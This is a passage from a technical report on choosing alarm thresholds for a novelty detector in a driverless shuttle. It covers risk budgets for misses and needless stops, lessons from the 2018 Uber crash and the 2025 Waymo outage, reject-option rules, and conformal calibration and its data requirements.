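The shuttle's target counts deaths, so a crash that kills ten people already counts ten times as much as a crash that kills one. A target could give deadlier crashes even more weight, as Dutch guidance for sites with dangerous substances has long done. Under that guidance, the tolerable frequency of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people is tolerated only a hundredth as often.

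One reason for such a rule is that a disaster can do damage beyond the deaths themselves, such as overwhelming local hospitals or leading a government to ban a technology that was saving lives. But the rule can also lead to more deaths overall, which is hard to justify to the people who would die in smaller accidents. Suppose a manufacturer can afford only one of two improvements. The first would prevent 0.3 expected deaths in crashes that kill one person, and the second would prevent 0.1 expected deaths in crashes that kill ten. Weighting each crash by the square of the number of deaths multiplies the second figure by ten and leaves the first unchanged, so the manufacturer would choose the second improvement even though the first would prevent more expected deaths.

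Uncertainty is a better reason for strictness. Developers have less data on severe crashes than on minor ones, so their estimates for severe crashes are more likely to be badly wrong. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the ISO annex already allows a safety factor that makes the acceptance criterion stricter than the accident statistics behind it. For the shuttle, the developer could use the upper end of the encounter rate's confidence interval, which would reduce the maximum miss rate from 1% to about 0.5%, and relax the limit as more driving records narrow the interval. An extra weight for large accidents, by contrast, would remain even if the estimates were perfect.

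## Limiting false alarms and choosing the operating point

The shuttle could meet the 1% miss limit by stopping at every frame, but then it couldn't transport anyone. The developer therefore also needs to limit false alarms. Needless stops annoy people and occasionally hurt them, so the developer can derive this limit from the accepted risk too.

### What a needless stop costs

When a shuttle brakes for nothing, a standing passenger may fall, or a cyclist may run into the back of it. Suppose that each needless stop has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. This is an assumption, which a developer would replace with an estimate from records of falls and rear-end collisions after buses brake hard. The invented risk budget set aside 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour for a reserve and for other causes, including needless stops. If needless stops get half of that, then

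maximum false stops per hour = risk budget ÷ risk of death per stop = 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 0.1

The shuttle may therefore stop needlessly at most once every ten hours. Its camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so if each false alarm causes a separate stop, the maximum false-alarm rate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per frame, or 1 in 360,000. The research convention of accepting 95% of ordinary inputs would give 1,800 false alarms an hour, which is 18,000 times the limit.

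When false alarms come in runs of consecutive frames, each run causes only one stop. With an average run of 50 frames, the limit would rise to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ false alarms per frame, and the 95% convention would cause 36 stops an hour, still 360 times the allowed number. The calculations below use the stricter limit of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, because a developer can't count on long runs before measuring them.

Passengers may want fewer false stops than the safety limit allows. At 0.1 false stops an hour, about 1 in 30 trips of 20 minutes would include one. An operator who wants no more than 1 in 100 such trips to include one should use a limit of 0.03 an hour instead.

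Regulators also care about disruption to the traffic behind the shuttle. The draft UN regulation on automated driving has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and in April 2026 the UK proposed clearer guidance on it. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the guidance would permit normal interactions in which other road users have to adapt their speed, such as slowing for traffic lights. A shuttle standing in an empty lane for no reason would probably not qualify.

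### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that meets both limits raises mostly false alarms. The shuttle has one novel encounter per 100 hours, and its detector catches 99% of them. That gives 0.0099 true alarms an hour, compared with 0.1 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are true. This happens because novel encounters have a low base rate, meaning they are rare compared with ordinary frames, so even a tiny error rate on ordinary frames produces more false alarms than true ones.

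| False stops per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1,800 (the 95% convention) | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 (the shuttle's limit) | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |

Since only a tenth of novel encounters would have led to a wrong action, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 prevents one.

This matters most when the alarm goes to a person. A remote operator at the limit sees about ten false alarms for every true one and may learn to dismiss alarms after a glance. If the operator wrongly dismissed 10% of the true alarms, the combined miss rate would rise from 1% to 10.9%, far over its limit. Wrongly dismissing 1% would raise it to almost 2%. A developer who relies on human confirmation should therefore measure how often people dismiss true alarms when false ones arrive at the expected rate, and count those dismissals as misses.

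### The suppressed braking in the 2018 Uber crash

Engineers can also program software to discount alarms. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's emergency braking involved the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a novelty detector, although the investigators did not describe one in the car.

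According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Failing to identify an object therefore made the car less cautious, although a novelty alarm is meant to make it more cautious.

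The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a feature called action suppression, so that it could verify the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, with 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because it was designed not to brake at full force when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision, not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian.

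The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. By the time the delay began, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Still, a second of braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the car's speed by about 25 km/h, if the car had reached that deceleration at once. Uber had reduced false alarms by accepting later braking, and it relied on the operator to make up for the delay without telling her when the delay began.

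A one-second check would suit the shuttle even less. In the earlier example of an object in view for two seconds, the shuttle can stop in time only if the alarm comes in the first half second, so the check would make every such encounter a miss.

### When a whole fleet asks for help at once

Even if false stops average 0.1 an hour, there can be a day when every shuttle stops at once. Something like this happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city.

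Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the San Francisco power outage, and that the outage caused a concentrated spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and in some cases the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes social media videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first.

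Waymo did not report the number of requests or the waiting times, but its account is credible on the main point because the company had little reason to invent a failure of its own service. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

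The arithmetic for a fleet of 1,500 shuttles shows how fast such a backlog can grow. At 0.1 false stops an hour each, the fleet makes 150 requests an hour. If each takes two minutes, five operators are busy on average, and a staff of ten has plenty of time. Now suppose a power cut makes every shuttle ask for help once every ten minutes. The fleet makes 9,000 requests an hour, and the ten operators can answer 300. After one hour, 8,700 shuttle requests are waiting, enough to occupy the staff for 29 hours. (In reality, a stopped shuttle would make no new requests, but most of the fleet would be standing in the road.)

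The shuttle's specification therefore needs a limit on simultaneous stops as well as on the average rate. It also needs a fallback that works without an operator, such as pulling over at the next safe place.

### Meeting both limits

A developer who has set a maximum miss rate and a maximum false-alarm rate can look for a threshold that meets both. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) defines this rule formally. The system must accept at least a given share of ordinary inputs and at most a given share of novel ones. Among the systems that meet both limits, the rule selects the one with the fewest errors on the ordinary inputs it accepts.

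Franc and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't require knowing how common novel inputs are. This helps less for the shuttle, because its 1% miss limit already depends on an estimated encounter rate.

For cases where the base rate is known, the paper also considers a limit on the share of accepted inputs that are novel. This would be a poor requirement for the shuttle. With one encounter of 20 frames every 100 hours, more than 99.999% of its frames are ordinary, so even a shuttle with no detector would appear to do very well.

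If a range of thresholds meets both limits, a developer would be wise to choose one that leaves a larger margin below the miss-rate limit, because the miss rate is harder to measure. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires only ordinary driving.

### Minimising expected harm

A developer can choose the threshold that minimizes the total expected harm from misses and false alarms, instead of setting a separate limit on each. This requires the likelihood ratio of each input, which is how many times more probable that input is among novel inputs than among ordinary ones.

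The expected harm of stopping is the probability that the input is ordinary times the cost of a false alarm. The expected harm of driving on is the probability that the input is novel times the cost of a miss. The shuttle should stop when driving on is worse, which works out as:

alarm if likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × share of ordinary inputs) ÷ (cost of a miss × share of novel inputs)

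For the shuttle, a false alarm causes 10⁻⁷ expected deaths. A miss causes 10⁻⁴, because one miss in ten leads to a wrong action and one wrong action in 1,000 leads to a death. If each novel encounter counts as a single frame, there are 3.6 million ordinary frames for every novel one. The threshold is therefore 10⁻⁷ × 3,600,000 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 3,600.

Even with a ratio of 3,600, a frame at this threshold has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being novel, because ordinary frames are so much more common. Stopping is still worthwhile because a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

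The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting an input and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) summarise the rule as declining to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining.

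Chow's rule covers errors on ordinary inputs, and the 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues extends it to novel ones. The best score is the expected loss if the input is ordinary plus a multiple of the likelihood ratio. The system should reject an input when this score exceeds the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the shuttle's model is unsure about a dim frame, and driving on would carry an expected 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths even if the frame were ordinary. This is half the cost of a needless stop, so the likelihood ratio only has to reach 1,800 to justify stopping. A pure novelty detector would not account for the risk of mistakes on ordinary frames.

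The right threshold also changes with the surroundings. On a market street with ten times as many novel encounters, the shuttle's threshold would fall from 3,600 to 360. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes change.

In theory, the likelihood ratio is the ideal score, because no other score gives a lower miss rate at any given false-alarm rate, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* explains. But calculating it requires the probability of each input among novel inputs, which nobody knows for unforeseen objects. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), ordinary data are enough to set a tolerable false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against misses also requires novel data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*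 (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

Expected harm is a net total, so it can fall even when the risk to pedestrians rises. The separate requirement to keep pedestrians and cyclists at least as safe as they are around buses must therefore still apply.

### Fixing the error rate and maximising coverage

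Errors and refusals can be hard to weigh against each other, for instance when an error injures a patient and a refusal takes up a doctor's time. In that case, a developer can set a maximum error rate for accepted inputs, then choose the threshold that accepts the most inputs without exceeding it. The share of inputs accepted is called coverage.

Suppose a program classifies 1,000 scans and a detector ranks them from most to least familiar. The program makes 5 errors on the first 500 scans, 15 on the next 300 and 40 on the last 200. Its error rate is 6% if it answers for every scan, 2.5% if it answers for only the first 800, and 1% if it answers for only the first 500. Plotting the error rate against the share of scans answered, for every possible threshold, gives a risk-coverage curve. A hospital that accepts an error rate of 2.5% can see from the curve that the program may handle the most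 familiar 80% of scans and should leave the rest to a radiologist.

In a 2021 paper, Franc and colleagues proved that when the probabilities are known, the best strategy under both this rule and Chow's is to reject an input if its expected loss exceeds a threshold. The rules differ only in how the threshold is found. Chow's threshold equals the loss assigned to a rejection, while this rule's threshold depends on the accepted error rate and on how common inputs of each difficulty are. A developer using this rule therefore doesn't need to assign a loss to rejections, but does need labelled test data with the same mix of inputs as the system will receive in service.

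In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) proposes that safety engineers use the risk-coverage trade-off to set requirements for a learned component. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tried this on three networks that assign every pixel of a street image to a class such as road or person. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes. The researchers rejected pixels whose outputs lay too far from those of correctly classified training pixels. They measured risk as one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, with overlap defined as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. They assumed that risk must be at most 15% and coverage at least 50%.

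The results for the network that coped best with unfamiliar datasets were:

| Dataset | Coverage at 15% risk | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, images held out from training | 99% | Yes |
| KITTI-360 validation images (Karlsruhe) | 93% | Yes |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 43% | No |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.6% | No |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.07% | No |

Reaching 50% coverage would have required raising the accepted risk slightly on A2D2, to 15.24%, but to 28.59% on BDD100K. The datasets also differ in camera position and labelling, so geography alone doesn't explain the poor results.

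Even these figures are optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold over the range of distances within each image, which they concede is infeasible on the road. For one network, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk because it discarded correct pixels before wrong ones. The 15% limit is also only an example. It applies to overlap between areas in an image, and converting it into deaths per hour would require the same kind of risk chain that led to the shuttle's 1%.

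The coverage rule suits the hospital, which can label a sample of its own scans and has a radiologist to read the rest. The expected-harm rule suits a developer who has good estimates of the harm from missed detections and false alarms, and of what novel inputs look like. Meeting both limits is the better rule for the shuttle, because its regulator sets a maximum level of harm and nobody can estimate the likelihood ratio for unforeseen objects.

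### When no threshold meets both limits

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, which would look good on many benchmarks. Suppose also that the scores of ordinary and novel frames follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then puts their centres 2.33 standard deviations apart. If each encounter is decided by a single frame, the possible operating points include these:

| Basis of the threshold | False-alarm rate per frame | Miss rate |
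|---|---|---|
| Shuttle's false-alarm limit | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 99% |
| 95% convention | 5% | 25% |
| Shuttle's miss limit | 50% | 1% |
| Lowest expected harm | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 99% |

The detector is almost useless at the false-alarm limit, and at the miss limit it raises an alarm on half of all ordinary frames. No threshold between these two comes close to meeting both limits. To meet both, the centres of the two curves would have to be 6.9 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.9999994.

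AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such extreme thresholds. The hypothetical detector from the start of the report has a lower AUROC, 0.92, but its scores for novel frames are more spread out. At the false-alarm limit, it would miss 91% of novel frames, somewhat fewer than the detector with the higher AUROC.

The expected-harm rule always produces a threshold, even when none meets the risk budget. In the last row of the table, the best threshold reduces deaths from missed novelty and needless stops by only 0.4% compared with having no detector. The total stays at almost 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, about 50 times the combined budget for the two causes. A developer who used only this rule could report an optimal threshold for a shuttle that was far too dangerous.

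Franc and colleagues compared four methods on synthetic data and required each to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. One method could not meet both limits at any threshold, although it tied for the top score on OSCR, a common metric that combines novelty detection with the classifier's accuracy.

### Ways to make the targets feasible

A developer in this position can combine frames, use a milder fallback, narrow the operating domain, improve the detector or decide not to deploy the system.

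Combining frames helps because random variation in the scores partly cancels out. If the frames in an encounter were independent, averaging the scores of nine would separate the two bell curves enough to meet both limits. But nine frames take 0.9 seconds, and in the earlier example only the first five arrive in time. With five, the detector would miss 25% of encounters at the false-alarm limit.

Successive frames are also far from independent. If the random variation in any two frames had a correlation of 0.5, the miss rate at the false-alarm limit would stay above 89% no matter how many frames the detector averaged.

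A detector can also accumulate evidence from frame to frame and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) describes two ways to set that threshold. Engineers can assign penalties to delays and false alarms, or they can fix the average time between false alarms, which for the shuttle would be 360,000 frames, or ten hours. When false alarms are very rare, the second approach comes close to the shortest worst-case delay that any method with the same false-alarm rate can achieve, but even the shortest possible delay may be too long when a person steps into the road.

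A detector can flag a hazard too late to prevent a collision. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) programmed a small wheeled robot called a Duckiebot to stop when a camera image scored above the 80th percentile of ordinary images, so about 20% of ordinary images would trigger a false alarm. They drove it towards an obstacle 40 times, and it hit the obstacle 5 times. In all 40 runs, at least one image captured before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the threshold, but in the five collisions the detector finished processing that image too late. Its last two computations before each collision took between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds each.

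Yuhas and colleagues then used the recorded scores to simulate other thresholds. Lower thresholds made the robot stop farther from the obstacle and reduced collisions, so they can compensate for a slow detector. But they also made the robot stop when the obstacle was not yet a danger. The experiment included no runs on a clear track, so it can't show how often the robot would have stopped with no obstacle present, but false alarms on 20% of images would keep it from getting far.

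A gentler fallback makes each false alarm less harmful. Suppose the shuttle slows to walking pace instead of stopping, and each slowdown has a 1 in a billion chance of killing someone. The budget then allows 10 false alarms an hour instead of 0.1. Slowing down also gives the camera time to record more frames, and the shuttle can then stop if the evidence gets stronger. But a slow shuttle can still hit someone. Henriksson and colleagues also point out that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and that the vehicle should then proceed with caution.

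Narrowing the operating domain reduces the number of novel encounters. If avoiding the market cut them to a tenth, the maximum miss rate would rise to 10%. Henriksson and colleagues likewise recommend restricting where the system operates if neither better performance nor safety measures are enough. However, the restriction makes the service less useful, and people near the market would still have to use the old buses.

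For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95, none of these changes is enough alone, but together they could be:

| Change | False-alarm limit per frame | Maximum miss rate | Miss rate at the false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 99% |
| Average five independent frames | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 25% |
| Slow down instead of stopping | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 87% |
| Avoid nine-tenths of novel encounters | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 99% |
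| All three | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 4% |

The last row generously assumes that slowing down protects people as well as stopping does and that the frames are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the miss rate in that row would be 67%, and the shuttle would fail again.

The most obvious remedy is to improve the detector. *Removable Defects* gives some reason for optimism by showing that, in theory, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the required improvement. Reducing the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about as many extra observations as reducing it from 10% to 1%. But this result assumes independent observations and a known distribution of novel inputs, and the shuttle has neither. A second sensor that works differently from the camera would make the observations more independent. Mittag and colleagues found less encouraging results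 with a simulated lunar lander. For the hardest faults, error rates at a fixed detection rate stayed high even with the best detector for each fault.

If none of this is enough, the shuttle should not run without a driver. The developer would need new accident records or driving data to justify revising the assumptions instead. The limits would be much easier to meet if a needless stop were a hundred times less dangerous or novel encounters a hundred times rarer. Either could turn out to be true, but a developer under pressure may be tempted to assume so without evidence.

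## Calibrating the threshold for a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The thresholds in the invented examples were exact because the scores followed known bell curves. In practice, a developer has only a sample of scores from ordinary frames. The developer can count the high scores in that sample to choose a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate within the allowed maximum. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but only if the sample resembles the ordinary frames that the shuttle will encounter in service.

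### Setting the threshold by counting

Let α be the maximum false-alarm rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside *n* ordinary inputs that played no part in training the model or the detector. These form the calibration set.
2. Remove any novel encounters, using the written definition of novelty.
3. Score every remaining input with the finished detector.
4. Sort the scores and use the *l*-th highest as the threshold, where *l* is the integer part of (*n* + 1) × α.
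5. Raise an alarm on any new input that scores above the threshold.

With 1,000 inputs and an α of 5%, *l* is 50, so the threshold is the 50th-highest score.

The first step should use data that the network was not trained on. Networks often give their training inputs lower scores than new ones, so a threshold set on training data would be too low and cause too many false alarms. In the second step, reviewers should not see the scores. If they discard ordinary frames for scoring high, they remove the frames that cause false alarms, and the threshold can again end up too low. They should still remove novel encounters, whose high scores can raise the threshold so far that the detector misses similar encounters in service.

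### The conformal p-value and its proof

The same rule has a second form, which gives each new input a number between 0 and 1:

conformal p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If 19 of 1,000 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 20 ÷ 1,001, or about 2%. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most α.

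This limits the probability of a false alarm to at most α if a new ordinary input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent inputs from the same source meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1, and its p-value is its rank from the top divided by *n* + 1. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if the rank is *l* or better, which has probability *l* ÷ (*n* + 1) and cannot exceed α. Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds.

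Anyone who copies the p-value formula from a paper should check whether the paper gives outliers high or low scores. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) give outliers low scores, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) give novel inputs high scores but print the same inequality. As printed, their formula would give the most novel inputs the highest p-values and raise alarms on the most familiar ones.

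### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The probability in the proof is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might draw. The developer has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may have a false-alarm rate above or below α.

The size of this variation is known exactly if the inputs are independent and the scores are continuous. For each of the *n* calibration scores, the share of all ordinary inputs that score higher is a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is the *l*-th smallest of these numbers, so it follows a Beta(*l*, *n* + 1 − *l*) distribution.

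With 1,000 calibration inputs and an α of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution. It lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets and exceeds 5% for 48% of them. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread is roughly one divided by the square root of *n* × α. Relative precision therefore depends on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold, and keeping it the same at a much lower α requires a much larger calibration set.

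Novello and colleagues checked the result on a collection of street-number images. They drew 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, set α to 10%, and estimated each set's actual false-alarm rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images. The 53 rates varied almost exactly as the formula predicts. For sets of this size, it puts 95% of rates between about 9.4% and 10.6%. All the images came from one collection, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test whether data from a real deployment would be exchangeable.

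### Thresholds that hold with a chosen confidence

A developer who wants more than an even chance of meeting the limit can choose a smaller *l*, which raises the threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) gives a procedure for finding the largest *l* for which the Beta distribution puts the false-alarm rate at or below α with the chosen confidence. For 1,000 inputs, an α of 5% and 95% confidence, *l* falls from 50 to 39, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 3.9%.

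The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. Reehorst and Schniter illustrate their method with an α of 5% and 90% confidence. With these settings, the average false-alarm rate has to be about 2.0% with 100 calibration inputs, 4.1% with 1,000 and 4.7% with 10,000. A developer with a small set therefore has to set the threshold higher than the limit alone would require, so the detector catches fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

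This method covers one α, which the developer must fix before seeing the calibration scores. Bates and colleagues provide a stronger correction that covers every threshold at once, so a developer can inspect the scores before choosing a threshold. They propose several versions, which differ greatly at the extreme thresholds that safety requires. The table compares these versions for 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence when the threshold is the highest calibration score.

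| Method | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None (average over calibration sets) | 0.10% |
| One threshold fixed in advance | 0.23% |
| All thresholds, Simes correction | 0.46% |
| All thresholds, asymptotic correction | 0.41%, but only approximate for a finite set |
| All thresholds, DKWM correction | 4.0% |

The DKWM correction adds the same amount at every threshold, and that amount is large relative to small false-alarm rates. Bates and colleagues put its bound above 10% in this example, but their formula gives 4.0%. Bates and colleagues also describe a fourth correction, which uses simulation to combine the strengths of the Simes and asymptotic corrections while keeping an exact guarantee. Novello and colleagues found it the tightest of the corrections with exact guarantees.

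Novello and colleagues use these corrections to report results, not to set a threshold. They replace the measured false-alarm rate in a benchmark with its upper bound and recalculate the AUROC. At a 99% confidence level, this typically lowers the AUROC by one or two percentage points. Detectors often differ by less than that, so some published rankings may be due to chance variation in the test data.

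*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) addresses detectors that use several scores at once. If a detector raises an alarm whenever any of five scores passes its own 5% threshold, it could raise false alarms on up to 25% of ordinary inputs. The paper's rule computes a p-value for each score, sorts the p-values and compares them with stricter cut-offs. With five scores, a target false-alarm rate α of 5% and the most cautious setting, the detector raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most 0.22%, if the two smallest are at most 0.44%, and so on up to all five at 1.1%. If the calibration set is large enough, the total false-alarm rate stays within α with the chosen confidence, however the scores depend on each other.

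Combining scores can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. On one network, eleven scores together detected 97% to 98% of the images from each of four novel datasets at a 10% false-alarm rate, while three existing methods detected 73% to 96%.

The shuttle's developer knows α before calibration because it comes from the risk budget for needless stops. The correction for a single threshold is therefore sufficient, and the stronger corrections would only reduce the number of detections.

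### How many frames the shuttle needs

The shuttle's limit is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ false alarms per frame, or about 1 in 360,000. With *n* calibration frames, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). If there are fewer than about 360,000 calibration frames, no score could trigger an alarm, and the detector would meet the limit without detecting anything.

With 360,000 independent frames, the threshold is the highest score in the set. This satisfies the limit on average, but there is still a 37% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is too high. For 95% confidence, the chance that every calibration frame scores below the permitted threshold has to be at most 5%:

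(1 − 1/360,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 1,080,000

A threshold that depends on one frame is fragile. Novel encounters occur once per 100 hours on average, so 30 hours of driving have a 26% chance of containing at least one. If the reviewers overlook it, its score may become the threshold. Using the tenth-highest score would reduce this risk but require about 5.7 million frames for the same confidence. If five scores were combined by Magesh and colleagues' most cautious rule, no single score could trigger an alarm alone with fewer than 8.2 million frames.

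### Why 30 hours of video may not be enough

At 10 frames a second, the shuttle records 1.08 million frames in 30 hours. That may not be enough, because the calculation assumed independent frames, and frames from the same drive are far from independent.

Thirty hours of video are still enough when frames within a few seconds of each other are similar, provided that separate runs of high scores are independent. If high scores come in runs of 50 frames, the video contains a fiftieth as many independent observations. But each run causes only one stop, so the limit permits 50 times as many alarm frames, and the two effects cancel.

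Conditions that last for hours or weeks are a more serious problem. Suppose that on one day in 20, low sun and wet roads produce scores high enough to cause ten false stops an hour, and that other days produce none. The average is 0.5 an hour, five times the limit. If the developer records a million frames over 30 hours on three randomly chosen days, there is an 86% chance that none of those days has these conditions and that the recording therefore misses the problem.

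### Calibrating on whole trips

One solution is to treat each trip as a single observation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. The detector raises an alarm when the model is too uncertain about a prediction. Each step in a run depends on the steps before it, so the steps are not exchangeable, but separate runs can be.

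Seo and colleagues first find a high quantile of the uncertainty within each calibration run, then set the threshold at a high quantile of those per-run values. This guarantees that, with at least a chosen probability, a new ordinary run will have no more than a chosen fraction of its steps above the threshold.

That fraction must be zero for the shuttle, since allowing even 1% of the 12,000 frames in a 20-minute trip would permit alarms on 120 frames. The developer should therefore score each trip by its highest-scoring frame. At 0.1 false stops an hour, about 1 trip in 30 may contain a false stop. The counting rule then needs at least 29 trips for a usable threshold and 89 for 95% confidence.

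Those 89 trips last about 30 hours, the same amount of driving as before, but the frames within a trip may now depend on each other in any way, as long as the trips are independent and typical of the service. Trips on the same day share the weather, so the developer should take each from a different day, chosen at random across the year. With 89 such days, the chance of recording no low-sun days falls from 86% to 1%. Spreading the trips out delays the launch, but it is a better use of 30 hours than recording continuously for three days.

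The guarantee limits the share of trips with a false stop, but not how many false stops each of those trips can have. If those trips tend to have several, the developer needs a stricter limit on their share.

### Alarms on accumulated evidence

The detector could also require several high scores before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, a rule that required five high scores in a row could use a threshold that 7.7% of ordinary frames exceed, because 0.077⁵ is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. A few hundred frames would be enough for a rough estimate of this threshold, and the shuttle would still have time to stop after five frames.

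The saving depends entirely on the assumption of independence. If high frames always came in long runs, the rule would raise an alarm on almost 7.7% of frames, or nearly 2,800 an hour. The developer can avoid the assumption by treating the combined evidence as a new score, such as the lowest of the last five frame scores, which is high only when all five are high. The developer then sets the threshold as before, using the new score's highest value on each calibration trip. This requires as many trips as a single-frame detector, so accumulating evidence does not reduce the amount of data needed, though it may separate ordinary from novel encounters better.

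### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value theory makes it possible to set a threshold above the highest scores in a small sample. A theorem by Balkema, de Haan and Pickands from the 1970s shows that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter ξ. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very high scores are relatively common, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit.

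The developer picks a level *u* that a small share *q* of ordinary frames exceed, fits σ and ξ to the excesses, and solves for the threshold:

threshold = *u* + (σ ÷ ξ) × ((*q* ÷ α)^ξ − 1)

When ξ is zero, the formula becomes *u* + σ × ln(*q* ÷ α).

For the invented detector from the start of the report, one ordinary frame in 100 scores above 53.3, and those frames exceed that level by 3.4 on average. The table keeps this average fixed and varies the shape of the tail to show how sensitive the answer is to it.

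| Assumed shape ξ | Threshold | Actual false stops per hour | Novel frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 74.1 | 0.19 | 90% |
| 0 | 81.0 | 0.006 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 91.9 | 0.00001 | 99% |
| Exact answer from the bell curve | 75.4 | 0.1 | 91% |

The stops per hour assume, as before, that each false alarm causes its own stop. An error of 0.1 in the shape can move the threshold by more than ten points. Estimating the shape to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes roughly 38,000 independent frames, about a tenth of the number needed for counting. Using the theoretical shape for a bell curve, which is zero, gives a threshold nearly six points too high here, because the theorem is accurate only at very high levels and one frame in 100 is not extreme enough.

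The method also assumes that the sample includes the causes of the highest scores. If mud splashes on the lens and produces very high scores once in 200,000 frames, a smaller sample will probably not include a splash, and the curve fitted to that sample will not predict those scores. Scores that cannot exceed 1, such as one minus the classifier's confidence, often bunch together near the limit and usually need a transformation before fitting.

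Extrapolation therefore gives an estimate without the guarantee that comes from counting. It can help a developer judge early whether a detector could meet the limit. Before launch, the developer should test the resulting threshold on new driving data. If false stops occur independently, 30 hours without one would give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 an hour. The test would need 47 hours if there were one false stop and 63 hours if there were two.

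### Checking thousands of inputs at once

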